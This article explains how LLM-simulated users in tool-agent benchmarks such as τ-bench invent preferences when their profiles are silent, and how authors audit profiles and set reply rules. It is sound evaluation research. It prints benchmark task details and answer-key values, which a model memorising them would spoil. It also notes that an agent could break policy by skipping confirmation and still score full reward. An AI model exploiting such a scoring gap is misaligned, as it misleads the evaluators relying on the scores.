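# Keeping simulated users faithful to their profiles in benchmarks of tool-using AI agents

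## What a simulated user does, and what counts as inventing a preference

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as looking up an order, cancelling a flight or changing an address, by calling functions that a developer has connected to it. Companies want such agents for work like customer service, where people explain what they want bit by bit, so a test of the agent needs someone for it to talk to. Recruiting real people for every run is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with an automatic score) therefore use a second language model to play the user.

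The simulated user, or simulator, is a second model that works from a profile, a private text that the agent never sees. The profile sets out who the user is, what they want, what they know and how they should behave. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang et al., 2026) defines the task as generating a participant's next utterance from the conversation so far and the context of the person the model is playing. When the agent asks about something that neither of these settles, the simulator tends to answer anyway, and its answer may be a preference that nobody wrote down.

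### How an episode runs

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) built the standard example, *τ-bench*, at the company Sierra, which released a first version in June 2024. Its two fictional businesses are an online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, and an airline with 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks. The agent gets a written policy for the business and a set of functions for reading and changing the database. Each task also has a user profile and an answer key, which the agent cannot see. The answer key lists the database changes that a correct agent would make and, in some tasks, the information that it should give the user.

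One retail task serves as the example throughout. The user is Mei Davis, postcode 80217. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention the two requests together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

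The simulated user opens with the request. The agent has to confirm her identity (by email, or by name and postcode), find the order, and notice that the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It should tell her about this limit, quote both sums, list the details of the action it proposes, get an explicit yes, and call the return function. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but none of its function calls. The episode ends when the model playing her outputs a fixed stop marker to signal that the conversation is finished. Yao and colleagues also limit the agent to 30 actions.

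The database functions are ordinary code and behave the same way every time, but the conversation varies. Yao and colleagues ran the agent's model at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most likely words. They ran the user's model at temperature 1, so the same customer phrases the same request differently from run to run. They wanted this variation because an agent that can handle only one phrasing is not very useful.

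### How the benchmark scores the agent

Once the episode is over, a program computes the task reward as a product of two checks:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database must be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to one particular credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". There is no partial credit. A reward of 1 also doesn't prove that the agent behaved well. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent that issued the return without first getting her confirmation would break the policy and still score 1.

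Average reward can hide an agent that succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday at the same task. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

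which is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. Take a task with 6 successes in 8 runs. There are 15 ways to pick two successful runs and 28 ways to pick any two, so pass^2 is 15/28, about 0.54. The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance of at least one success, and for the same runs pass@2 is 27/28.

The original scores are out of date. In 2024 the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged about 61% in retail and 35% in airline, with a retail pass^8 under 25%. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used GPT-5.5 as the agent on later versions of the same two domains and got average rewards as high as 0.89 and 0.92. The rewards varied with the model that played the user.

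### Why one made-up answer can flip the score

Comparing databases is only fair if the profile leads to one outcome. Yao and colleagues use payment methods as an example when describing how they wrote the tasks. If the instruction does not specify a payment method, the user may answer differently in different runs, and the final database will then differ too.

Suppose a customer has both a credit card and a gift card, and the profile mentions neither. The agent asks where to send the refund, as the policy requires. The simulated user picks the credit card in the first run and the gift card in the second. The agent does what the customer asked both times, but if the answer key lists the credit card, the agent scores 1 in the first run and 0 in the second.

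pass^k magnifies the damage. Imagine an agent that never errs, paired with a simulated user that names the wrong card in one run out of ten. The average reward is 0.9, which looks tolerable, but pass^8 is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 0.43, and a reader would conclude that the agent is unreliable. Luck can also run the other way. A simulated user might happen to volunteer the very option in the answer key and spare a careless agent the trouble of asking.

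*EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, derives the correct final database on the explicit assumption that the simulated user follows its assigned goal and decision logic. If the user departs from these, the agent may not produce that database even if it makes no mistakes.

Yao and colleagues defend imperfect simulators by suggesting that real users also vary in skill and knowledge, and that coping with this is the agent's job. This seems right for one of their examples, a customer who fails to double-check a recommended lamp, because a good agent could have recommended the right lamp to begin with. The defence doesn't apply to the refund, because a real customer who says "gift card" has told the agent what she wants, and an agent that complies has done its job.

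### The kinds of error

A silent question is one the agent asks that the profile neither answers nor implies an answer to. Most inventions come from silent questions, but a simulated user can go wrong in other ways, and anyone labeling transcripts needs to tell these errors apart. The lines below are made-up examples based on the Mei Davis profile.

| Kind | What the simulated user does | Example |
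|---|---|---|
| Invented preference | States a wish, choice or constraint that the profile neither gives nor implies | The agent asks where the refund should go: "Gift card, please." |
| Invented fact | States a detail about the user or the world that neither the profile nor a tool result supports | The agent asks for an email address: "It's meidavis80@example.com." |
| Premature disclosure | Gives true profile information before the agent asks for it | In the first message: "I'm Mei Davis, 80217, and if I can only do one, I want the bigger saving." |
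| Abandoned goal | Drops or changes what the profile tells it to pursue | The agent explains that only one request is possible: "Forget it, then. Bye." |
| Harmless improvised wording | Chooses its own phrasing or tone, with no bearing on the task | "Ugh, not my day. The bottle's going back." |

An invented fact often causes an error. If Mei Davis makes up an email address, the lookup will probably fail, and if she names a card that is not on her account, the payment function returns an error. The agent can then ask again. But if she invents a preference between two real cards, nothing fails, because no record contradicts it.

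Published lists of simulator errors mostly do not separate invented preferences from invented facts. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades simulated users on twelve pass-or-fail criteria. One is hallucination, and the examples given are all facts, namely order numbers, account information, device status and "other business details". Jain and Sandhu have a "groundedness" family that covers unsupported personal or device details and invented answers to things the user does not know. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that operate a phone, applies the label "fabricated" to any concrete detail found nowhere in the profile or task context. An invented preference would fit under either of the last two headings, but the totals would not show how many there were. *iPrefBench* does report that its grounding failures arose when the agent asked an unnecessary question and the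 simulator, having no direct answer, had to improvise.

A simulated user can also invent something by agreeing. Zheng and colleagues call it ungrounded confirmation when the agent proposes something wrong, or something the user was never given, and the simulated user says yes. This can happen in every τ-bench task that changes the database, because the agent must list the details of the change and ask for confirmation. If the agent says it will refund the money to a gift card and the user replies "Yes, go ahead", the agent made the choice, but the database changes just as it would if the user had asked for a gift card. It makes sense to count such a yes as an invented preference when it settles a choice and as an invented fact when it confirms a detail.

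Premature disclosure differs from both in that everything the user says is true, but the user says it too early. This is a mistake only because it breaks a standing rule. The simulators that Jain and Sandhu tested all had an instruction to reveal information progressively and to wait for the agent to ask. One of them still opened a telecom task by giving its name and phone number, which removed the information-gathering step that the task was meant to test.

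A simulated user who abandons the goal contradicts the profile, while one who invents a preference adds something the profile doesn't contain. Mei Davis's profile includes an instruction for what to do if she can have only one request, so "Forget it, then" contradicts it. "Gift card, please" doesn't contradict anything in the profile, but it adds a preference that isn't there. Jain and Sandhu's version of the goal-abandonment category also includes stopping too early and accepting an outcome that the profile forbids.

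Improvised wording is the hardest to control, because whether a remark is harmless depends on the business's policy. If the simulated user says that the water bottle leaks, that is an invented fact, but it changes nothing because the shop takes returns without asking for a reason. In τ-bench's airline domain, an economy ticket more than 24 hours old is refundable only if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the passenger bought insurance and has a health or weather reason. An improvised "I've come down with flu" could therefore turn a request that the agent should refuse into one it should grant.

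The remaining errors are easier to recognise. A simulated user may withhold information it has when the agent asks for it, mix up two orders, miss an if-then instruction in its profile, repeat itself in a loop, or leave out the stop marker. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, the profile comes in separate parts and the simulated user can have its own tools, such as the settings of a mock phone. A simulated user with tools can also claim to have taken an action that it didn't take. Jain and Sandhu quote a simulator saying that it is turning off airplane mode while the phone's state shows the mode still on.

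An error of any of these kinds is critical if it can stop a correct agent from succeeding, and benign if it cannot. "Gift card, please" is critical under Mei Davis's current answer key, but it would be benign if the key accepted any refund method.

### When a profile implies an answer

No profile can answer every possible question word for word, so the definition of invention depends heavily on what "implies" means. A workable test is to replace the simulated user's reply with alternatives and check whether they conflict with the profile, the standing rules or anything the agent has already established in the conversation. If every alternative conflicts, the profile implies the reply. If some alternative fits just as well, the reply is an invention.

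Suppose the agent offers Mei Davis a fabric office chair at $514.34 or a mesh one at $544.29. Her profile doesn't mention fabric or mesh, but it specifies that she wants the cheapest version. That implies the answer "the fabric one", and choosing the mesh chair would contradict her profile.

The refund is a borderline case. The profile doesn't include a refund method, but the answer key lists a credit card. Shop policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Because the user is in debt, she might want the money back on her credit card to reduce the balance, or on a gift card so that she has something to spend this week. Both readings fit the text, so her debt is only a hint, and an agent that offers her both options has asked a silent question, one that the profile doesn't answer.

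But if her account has no gift card and the agent tells her the money can only go back to her credit card, she has no choice to make, so replying "OK" does not invent a preference. The same profile can therefore be complete for one customer record and incomplete for another. The simulated user cannot see the database, so the person writing the task has to check the profile against it.

### Keeping to the profile is not the same as resembling a person

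Profile fidelity, the concern so far, is how well the simulated user keeps to its profile and standing rules. It differs from human realism, which is how closely the simulated user's behaviour matches that of real people in the same task. Jain and Sandhu say their own score measures "contract adherence, not human realism", and the two can conflict. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people play τ-bench retail customers from written instructions. In a sample of failed conversations, they traced the failure mainly to the user in 62.2% of the human cases and 40% of the simulated ones, and attributed the difference to people's ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. A simulator that copied those people well would be more realistic but less faithful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*,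 compared simulators with 451 real participants and found the simulators too cooperative and too quick to give complete information. A simulator could have these faults without inventing anything. Realism and fidelity are still compatible up to a point. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators to leave preferences unstated and answer incompletely, as people do, but requires that the scenario make available whatever the user withholds. The terminology is inconsistent, since *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses "user fidelity" for resemblance to real users, while Jain and Sandhu's "User Fidelity Score" measures obedience to the profile. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, avoid the confusion by scoring the match to a population's habits separately from the preservation of one user's goals, constraints and persona, because a simulator can reproduce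 those habits while pursuing the wrong goal in a particular conversation.

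## Writing a profile that leaves little to invent

τ-bench scores an agent mainly on the final database, so the details a simulated user invents matter most when they change that database. The agent can change it only by calling certain functions. Barres and colleagues count seven of these in the online shop and six in the airline. Each takes arguments, the values the agent has to fill in, such as an order number or a payment method. A task author can find most of the gaps that could affect the database by checking the profile against each argument before running any conversations.

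### Auditing the arguments

The audit covers one task at a time. For every argument of every function that changes the database, the author asks where a correct agent would get the value, and marks the argument as one of the following:

- fixed by the profile, if the profile states or implies the value
- fixed by policy, if the business's rules and the customer's record permit only one value
- discoverable, if the agent can look the value up, as it can find an order number once it has the customer's name and the item
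- open, if the rules permit two or more values and the profile doesn't choose between them

If a profile omits a value that a tool call needs, the simulated user has to invent it when the agent asks. For example, the τ-bench shop policy allows only two reasons for cancelling an order, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake", and the order record can store the reason. If the profile tells the user to cancel an order but gives no reason, the simulated user has to pick one, and the final database may depend on that choice.

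The audit should include functions that the answer key never uses, because a conversation can drift towards them, for example from a return to an exchange. It should also include the lookup that confirms the customer's identity, even though it doesn't change the database. If the answer key requires the agent to give the user some information, the profile needs a line that makes the user want it.

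### Mei Davis's refund

Whether the refund method missing from Mei Davis's profile is a real gap depends on her account record. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, print the task together with a transcript in which the agent looks up her account and her order. The audit of the correct action comes out like this:

| What the agent must settle | Correct value | Where the value comes from | Mark |
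|---|---|---|---|
| Return or exchange | Return | She prefers the bigger saving. The bottle brings back $54.04. The cheapest pet bed saves $14.18 and the cheapest chair $27.46, together $41.64. | Fixed by the profile |
| Order | #W2890441 | She has two orders, and only this one contains the bottle. | Discoverable |
| Item | The water bottle | The profile names it. | Fixed by the profile |
| Refund method | Mastercard ending in 1037 | Policy allows the original payment method or an existing gift card. Her account holds one payment method, the card that paid for the order. | Fixed by policy |

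So the missing refund method does no harm, because the agent still has to ask about it but only one answer is possible. If the simulated user says "Gift card, please", that is less risky than it looks from the profile and the answer key alone. A correct agent replies that she has no gift card on file and offers the credit card. The run fails only if the simulated user then refuses the return. In the transcript from Mishra and colleagues, the agent names the Mastercard and the user agrees to it.

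This result depends on her record and on the function. For an exchange, the policy requires the customer to name a payment method for the price difference and doesn't restrict it to the original one. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, includes an exchange conversation with Sofia Li, another customer of the same shop, who has a PayPal account and two credit cards. If a profile for her named no payment method, a simulated user could pick any of the three, so the profile wouldn't determine the function's payment argument.

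A different task with Mei Davis shows an open argument in practice. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, built simulated users that are difficult to deal with but are meant to keep to their goals. In one transcript, Davis wants to return a broken office chair, then changes her mind and asks to exchange it for the same item. The agent offers her a choice between her credit card and a gift card (which she doesn't have), and she picks the credit card. But the shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product, so the agent lists eleven other chairs and asks which she wants, giving one item number as an example of how to reply. The simulated user picks the chair from the example, a black leather one that costs $4.48 more than hers. Nothing it had said earlier pointed to that chair, and the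 list included cheaper ones that would have made more sense for a customer in debt.

This run first went wrong when a request that the policy rules out forced the user to choose again. The agent's function call then exchanged the old chair for itself instead of the one the user had chosen. Sharma and colleagues present the run as an agent failure, which is a fair description of that last step. An audit would catch the earlier problem by checking "the same item" against the exchange rules.

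An author can close an open argument in the profile, the customer record or the scoring. The profile can include a line such as "if asked, you want the refund on your gift card". If the customer record holds only one usable payment method, the question has only one possible answer and the profile can stay as it is. The τ-bench shop settles Mei Davis's refund this way, whether by design or by luck. The author can also make the scoring more tolerant. *TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks from Apple, requires a text message's recipient number to match exactly, but its wording only has to be similar to the expected text. This suits free text because no profile could fix every word.

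### Fields for what the user knows, doesn't know and wants

The original τ-bench profile is a single paragraph. Barres and colleagues split it into a reason for the call, known information, unknown information and task instructions. In one of their airline profiles, Sophia Silva wants a one-way flight from Chicago to Philadelphia on May 26. Her known information is her name and user ID, and her unknown information is the number of the flight she took on the same route on May 10. The task instructions tell her to book that same flight and no other, so the agent has to look up the number.

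The "unknown" field lets the simulated user truthfully say it doesn't know something, when it might otherwise invent an answer. Another profile, for the shop customer Ivan Hernandez, specifies that he doesn't remember his email address. Mei Davis's profile has no such line, so when an agent asks for her email, the model has to infer that it should decline and offer her name and postcode instead.

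Sophia Silva's task instructions read like the result of an argument audit. They specify the cabin, the seats, the baggage, the insurance, the form of payment and the second passenger's name and date of birth. She will pay up to $500, and if and only if the price is higher, she will drop the second passenger and book only for herself. This conditional preference covers every price, including exactly $500, and makes clear what to give up. If the instructions said only "you don't want to spend more than $500", the simulated user would have to invent a response to a higher fare, and it might drop the passenger in one run and abandon the booking in the next.

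In her profile, she wants to pay with "only one of your certificates" (travel vouchers). This line still needs checking against her account, because if more than one certificate covers the fare, the profile leaves out which one to use.

Ivan Hernandez wants to remove an air purifier from an order. If that isn't possible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund goes to a gift card. Otherwise, he wants to cancel nothing. His profile gives no cancellation reason. Whether he needs one depends again on the record, because the shop refunds a cancelled order to the original payment method. If he paid by credit card, the order should not be cancelled, so he needs no reason. If he paid with a gift card, the cancellation goes ahead and the simulated user can choose the reason.

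A simulated user can act on a conditional preference only if the agent reveals that the condition applies. In the transcript from Mishra and colleagues, the agent never told the simulated user, Mei Davis, that she could have only one of her two requests. Because it offered to do both, her preference for the bigger saving never came into play, and she was not wrong to agree.

### Standing rules and example dialogues

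Since no profile covers everything, benchmark authors also put general rules in the simulator's prompt, the same for every task. Under the τ²-bench rules, the model must not make up anything the scenario doesn't provide or invent the results of tool calls, and it must treat missing information as "unknown or unavailable". It should also disclose information gradually. If the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue, the model can end the conversation with an out-of-scope marker.

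This ban works better for facts than for preferences. A customer can plausibly not know an order number, but "unknown" is an odd reply to "credit card or gift card?", and a model could reasonably think that choosing between two real options isn't making up information. Of the prompts that Sharma and colleagues print, the one for a restaurant and train booking explicitly forbids made-up preferences. The one for the Mei Davis chair exchange forbids a long list of made-up facts, from order numbers to payment details, but doesn't mention preferences, and it lets the user confirm the exchange with details that the agent has brought up. The simulated user then took its choice of chair from an example the agent gave. A single transcript can't show that the omission caused this, but adding "preferences or choices" to a ban is easy.

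Paraphrasing can also change what a simulated user asks for. The τ²-bench prompt tells the model not to repeat its instructions word for word, so that the conversation sounds natural. In the run from Mishra and colleagues, which used the original benchmark, Mei Davis asked for "cheaper" versions of the bed and the chair when her profile said "cheapest". The shop stocks at least five chairs that cost less than hers, so "cheaper" doesn't identify which one she wants. To protect a word like this, the profile's author can add an instruction to keep it exact.

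Even with these rules, simulated users often make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 50 retail and 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user. They found user errors in 40% of the retail conversations and 47% of the airline ones, and critical errors in 12% and 13%, respectively. These figures cover every kind of simulator error, so the share due to inventions is unknown.

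Lu and colleagues measured what individual parts of the prompt contribute. They started with a prompt that contained the user's goal and general instructions, including instructions to use only the information provided and not to make up false information. One goal was to postpone an upcoming reminder to 5 p.m. the next day. When the agent asked for more detail about the reminder, the simulated user replied that it was about a doctor's appointment, a detail that wasn't in its goal.

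They then added two parts. The first, which they call a knowledge boundary, sets out what the user should and shouldn't know. For this task, it includes the text of the reminder, which is about buying a navy bathing dress, so the model can recognise the right reminder when the agent finds it. It also instructs the model not to leak that text and states that the user has no more information. The second is an example dialogue, visible only to the simulator, in which the agent asks the same question and the user replies that they have no more information.

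Lu and colleagues hand-annotated 1,032 conversations in which GPT-4o played both the user and the agent. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the simulated user failed in each way.

| Simulator prompt | Hallucination | Failure to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and general instructions | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| With knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| With knowledge boundary and example dialogue | 6.97% | 0.77% |

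The knowledge boundary removed more than a third of the hallucinations. The example dialogue hardly reduced them further, but it nearly eliminated failures such as the simulated user slipping into the assistant's role. Because Lu and colleagues added the parts in a fixed order, the table can't show what an example dialogue would do without a knowledge boundary. The model is also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current simulators. The finding more likely to last is that telling the model specifically what the user does and doesn't know lowered the hallucination rate from 12.4%, even though a general ban was already in place.

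### Trial runs and the faults they miss

The next step is to run the task. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, let an agent try the task, read the conversation, reworded whatever had allowed more than one outcome, and tried again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguous ones. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues added a way for reviewers to correct a passing mistake by the agent or the simulated user that would end a trial conversation early, so that the later parts of the task are also tested. The reviewers then look for instructions that give too little or too much information and for tasks with more than one solution.

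Trial runs are good at exposing gaps that a simulated user fills differently each time, but much worse at exposing a gap that the model always fills the same way. If the model playing the user picks the original payment method in all 40 runs and the answer key happens to agree, the task looks sound until somebody switches to a model that picks a different method. An audit finds this gap because it doesn't depend on what any particular model does.

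Neither method helps much if nobody checks the answer key. Mishra and colleagues reviewed τ-bench conversations by hand and recalculated the scores without the faulty tasks. Their pass^5 figures imply that they dropped 16 of the 50 airline tasks for errors in the answer key and another 3 for user-instruction errors, their term for a simulated user departing from its instruction. With five runs per task, pass^5 is the share of tasks that the agent solved every time. For one agent it rose from 0.20 to 0.294 and then to 0.323, which fits 10 tasks solved out of 50, then out of 34, then out of 31. Answer-key errors were the bigger problem in the airline domain, where removing the tasks that had them raised the agent's average reward from 0.42 to 0.55, and removing the other 3 raised it to 0.60. The same arithmetic gives 3 and 7 for the 115 retail tasks, where user-instruction errors were the bigger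 problem.

Sierra's τ³-bench release (2026) lists more than 75 further task fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains, based on *SABER*, an analysis by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues. The fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints and add missing fallback behaviours. Sierra doesn't break down the total in its announcement, so it is unclear how many fixes concerned user instructions. Those for ambiguous instructions certainly did. Those for missing fallbacks probably did too, if the term means what the user should do when the agent refuses the first request, as in Ivan Hernandez's profile. Incorrect expected actions are faults in the answer key, and impossible constraints could be in either the answer key or the user instructions.

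These faults remained after the 40 runs per retail task and the later review for τ²-bench, so anyone starting a new benchmark should expect to miss some too. It makes sense to number each version of the tasks and keep scores from different versions separate.

### What the extra detail costs

The more a profile contains, the more the simulated user can reveal. *LifeMem* (2026), a paper on agents that reuse past experience, prints a τ-bench conversation with a customer called Omar Anderson. His first message contains his name, his postcode, the order number, both items to return and the internal code of the credit card for the refund. He even says that he is "logical, independent, relaxing, polite". The task leaves him nothing to invent, but he discloses so much at the start that the agent looks up the account and the order and issues the return without asking any questions.

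A partial remedy is to attach a condition to each line that exists only to close a gap. Sophia Silva's profile, for example, says she wants a one-way ticket if the agent asks. *JUMPSTARTER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of planning software, similarly gives its simulated users a separate category of information to reveal only when explicitly asked. The model may still ignore these conditions. The knowledge boundary in *TOOLSANDBOX* carries the same risk, since it gives the model the reminder's text and tells it not to pass it on. Closing a gap in the customer record avoids this risk because the simulated user never sees the record.

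Longer profiles also make the prompt longer, but a few more lines add little to the cost. In τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, the simulated user cost about 6 cents per task and the agent about 9. A more serious problem could be that the simulated user follows a longer prompt less faithfully. Mishra and colleagues found that simulated users typically strayed from their instructions late in a conversation, and they blame the difficulty of following instructions over a long context. They didn't compare short profiles with long ones, however, so it's uncertain how much a longer profile contributes.

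A third drawback is that the user becomes scripted. Ivan Hernandez's instructions specify what he asks first and how he responds to each refusal, which makes his runs easy to compare. But they leave an agent little chance to show that it can help an undecided customer, and many real customers have no opinion about where a refund should go until someone asks them. This is acceptable in a test of whether the agent follows policy, but in a test of how well it helps people make up their minds, the author might prefer to leave the choice open and accept several outcomes in the answer key.

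I would write profile lines that settle an open tool-call argument, supply required information or cover a likely refusal. I would not try to answer every question an agent might ask, because answers about things like the weather in Denver or the customer's favourite colour rarely affect the database.

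## Deciding what the user says when the profile is silent

No matter how careful the audit is, some agent will ask something the profile doesn't settle, and the simulated user has to respond. Benchmarks use very different responses, from saying "I don't know" to ending the conversation immediately. The choice affects scores because each response leaves the agent with a different amount of freedom, which the answer key has to match.

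### Facts, preferences and consent

Sometimes the agent asks for a fact that the user could know but the profile omits, such as an email address or the day a fault began. The simulated user should say that it can't provide the fact, because the customer record or the mock phone can often contradict an invented one. Barres and colleagues' rule in τ²-bench is to treat missing information as unknown, which works as long as an agent acting correctly can proceed without it. In one of their telecom conversations, the agent offers to identify a customer called John Smith by phone number, by customer ID, or by name and date of birth. His profile includes his name and number but no date of birth, so he gives the number. If the agent insisted on the date of birth, "I don't know" would make him sound like an impostor. It is safer to copy facts that everybody knows about themselves from the customer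 record into the profile.

No record can contradict a made-up preference. If the agent asks whether the customer would like a morning or an evening flight and the profile doesn't cover flight times, any definite answer is an invention. Answering "no preference" also adds something, since omitting flight times from a profile doesn't mean the customer is indifferent to them, but it rules out no outcome that the profile permitted. A benchmark can also include a rule that the user has no preference about anything the profile leaves open, so that this answer follows from the rules instead of being invented.

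Requests for consent need a different rule because "no preference" is not a yes. If the shop's agent asks for an explicit yes and the simulated user answers "no preference", a correct agent can't proceed. Whether the user should say yes depends on what the agent has proposed, and a profile can settle this in advance. In another telecom task, for example, John Smith is willing to add 2 GB of data to his account if necessary but doesn't want to change his plan.

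When the profile doesn't say how to answer an offer, the simulated user should accept what meets its stated goals and decline extras. If the agent offers travel insurance for $30 and the profile doesn't mention insurance, the simulated user shouldn't default to "either is fine", because that would let the agent spend the customer's money. A standing rule can also cover this by telling the simulated user to treat the profile's list of goals as complete.

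### The replies in use

The simplest policy is for the simulated user to say "I don't know" whenever its profile contains no answer. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) used this policy in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, where they trained a model to ask people about their taste in films. They take the reply to mean that the user has no specific preference, but the agent can't be sure of that. A customer who doesn't know whether she wants a morning flight might be indifferent, or she might want help deciding, so an agent could reasonably ask again. The ambiguity does little harm in the film study because the agent is tested on how much of the user's profile it can reconstruct, and an "I don't know" uses up only one question. The researchers also fine-tuned the simulator on questions that a language model had generated from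 the profiles. Such questions have answers in the profile, so this training would give the simulator little practice at saying "I don't know".

Simulators that predate language models had a clearer answer for details missing from the profile. *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes agenda-based simulators, which generate responses around a specific objective and can run on simple rules. In a restaurant-search simulator, the objective is typically a list of slots such as area, food and price range, and the fixed answer for an empty slot is "don't care". The scorer checks only the filled slots, so any restaurant that matches those is correct.

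When the profile is silent, a simulated user can say that it has no preference. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can ask five questions before tailoring an answer, such as an explanation of a medical problem, to a particular user. It follows the protocols of an earlier benchmark called PrefDisco. If a question matches none of the user's listed preferences, the prompt offers two replies. "I don't have a strong preference about that" leaves the choice open, while "whatever you think is best" hands it to the agent. Such questions are the normal case in this test because a user cares about only 2 to 4 of the 15 criteria on average. An agent that picked questions at random would ask about something missing from the profile about three times out of four, or more.

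Two consecutive instructions in the same prompt conflict. Under the first, the model must not make up preferences. Under the second, if a question seems related to the user's background but matches no listed preference, the model should give "a reasonable brief answer" based on the persona. The model has to decide which one applies. In one printed conversation, the simulated user is a violin maker from Kraków, described as a meticulous perfectionist. His two listed preferences are to see symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and to take in information at his own pace. When the agent asks how much he cares about error prevention on a scale of 1 to 5, he answers 5. That fits his persona, but neither listed preference implies it. (The simulator may have had a longer list than the printed one, because Bose and colleagues removed common preferences from the benchmark.) Here, an invented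 preference mostly wastes the agent's effort, because the judge model grades the explanation only on the user's true preferences, but in a booking task it could change the database.

People working from a written brief also fill gaps this way, which is separate from real customers forming preferences on the spot. In the data Wang and colleagues used, a crowd worker was playing someone who wanted cheat codes for PlayStation 2 games. When asked what types of games they liked, the worker wrote "Role playing".

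Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, study ambiguous requests, such as a query about "senior" employees that could refer to age, rank or length of service. Their simulated user answers only from a short list of preferences. To any other question it replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment", which goes further than "no preference" by telling the agent to decide. This is fair because the listed preferences together leave exactly one correct answer, so nothing outside the list can change the result. For requests with unlimited possible interpretations, they instead accept any reasonable assumption about whatever the list omits.

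They still count such a question as an "irrelevant clarification", with a penalty that grows as the conversation goes on:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{I^{\,1 - r/|P|}}$$

Here *I* is the number of sensible interpretations of the request, |*P*| is the number of listed preferences, and *r* is the number of those preferences the agent has learned or guessed correctly so far. With four interpretations and two listed preferences, the penalty for an unnecessary question is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 once one preference is settled, and 1 once both are. The penalty doesn't affect the accuracy score, but a single unnecessary question stops the conversation from counting as "clean".

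Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. On a set of general-knowledge questions, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But the penalty for irrelevant questions rose from 0.02 to 0.91, and the share of clean conversations fell from 32% to 25%. The model also repeated itself far more, so questions the profile doesn't answer explain only part of the drop in clean conversations. Some of the penalized questions may have been sensible, since an agent can't see the list.

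A harsher reply is "irrelevant". Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, use it in a test on financial tables. The simulator gets the one clarifying question that the agent ought to ask, along with the answer to it. For example, if the user wants the percentage change in net sales, the expected question is which product category they mean. An agent that asks whether to round the figure gets the single word "irrelevant". From this it learns that its question lies outside the test, which isn't something a customer would tell it, and it still doesn't know the product category. (BIRD-INTERACT, a benchmark for database queries, similarly refuses questions that it classes as unanswerable.)

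This makes the results harder to interpret. After fine-tuning, two small models correctly chose to ask on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns, but reached the right final answer in only 28% and 18% of those cases. Su and Healey conclude that the bottleneck is answering after clarification. They also acknowledge that a model can decide to ask but then ask the wrong thing. When that happened, the model received no information, so the low figures reflect both poor questions and failures to answer correctly after a good question.

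The most drastic option is the out-of-scope marker in τ²-bench, which ends the run when the scenario gives the model too little information to continue. The prompt doesn't specify when to use the marker and when to follow the rule that missing information is unknown. If the agent asks "morning or evening?", either could apply, and two models playing the same user might well choose differently.

A simulated user can also make an arbitrary choice and say it is flexible, as in "Evening, but morning works too". The closest published design is in *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark with shopping and travel tasks. Some of its users have a first choice that they are willing to relax, but they admit this only after the agent signals that it is having difficulty. The scenario specifies both the first choice and the flexibility, so the user invents nothing. If a simulator improvises a first choice, the agent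 will naturally try to satisfy it, even though it isn't in the scenario.

*AcCoRD* also has preferences that the user reveals only when the agent brings up the specific attribute, and the simulator deflects general questions about them. A deflection must not sound like "no preference", because an agent that heard "no, nothing else" would be right to stop asking and would then fail for missing a preference the user had denied having.

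A simulated user who says that any option is fine can also hide bad questions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user looking for the sports section of the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel. When the search system asked which medium they preferred for the newspaper, the human reference answer was "I don't understand", but GPT-4 replied, "Either a physical or digital format works for me". They worry that replies like this would teach a search system that the quality of its questions doesn't matter. The same objection applies to "no preference". It matters in a test of how well an agent asks questions, but much less in one that scores the final database, where a pointless question does little damage.

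### Morning or evening?

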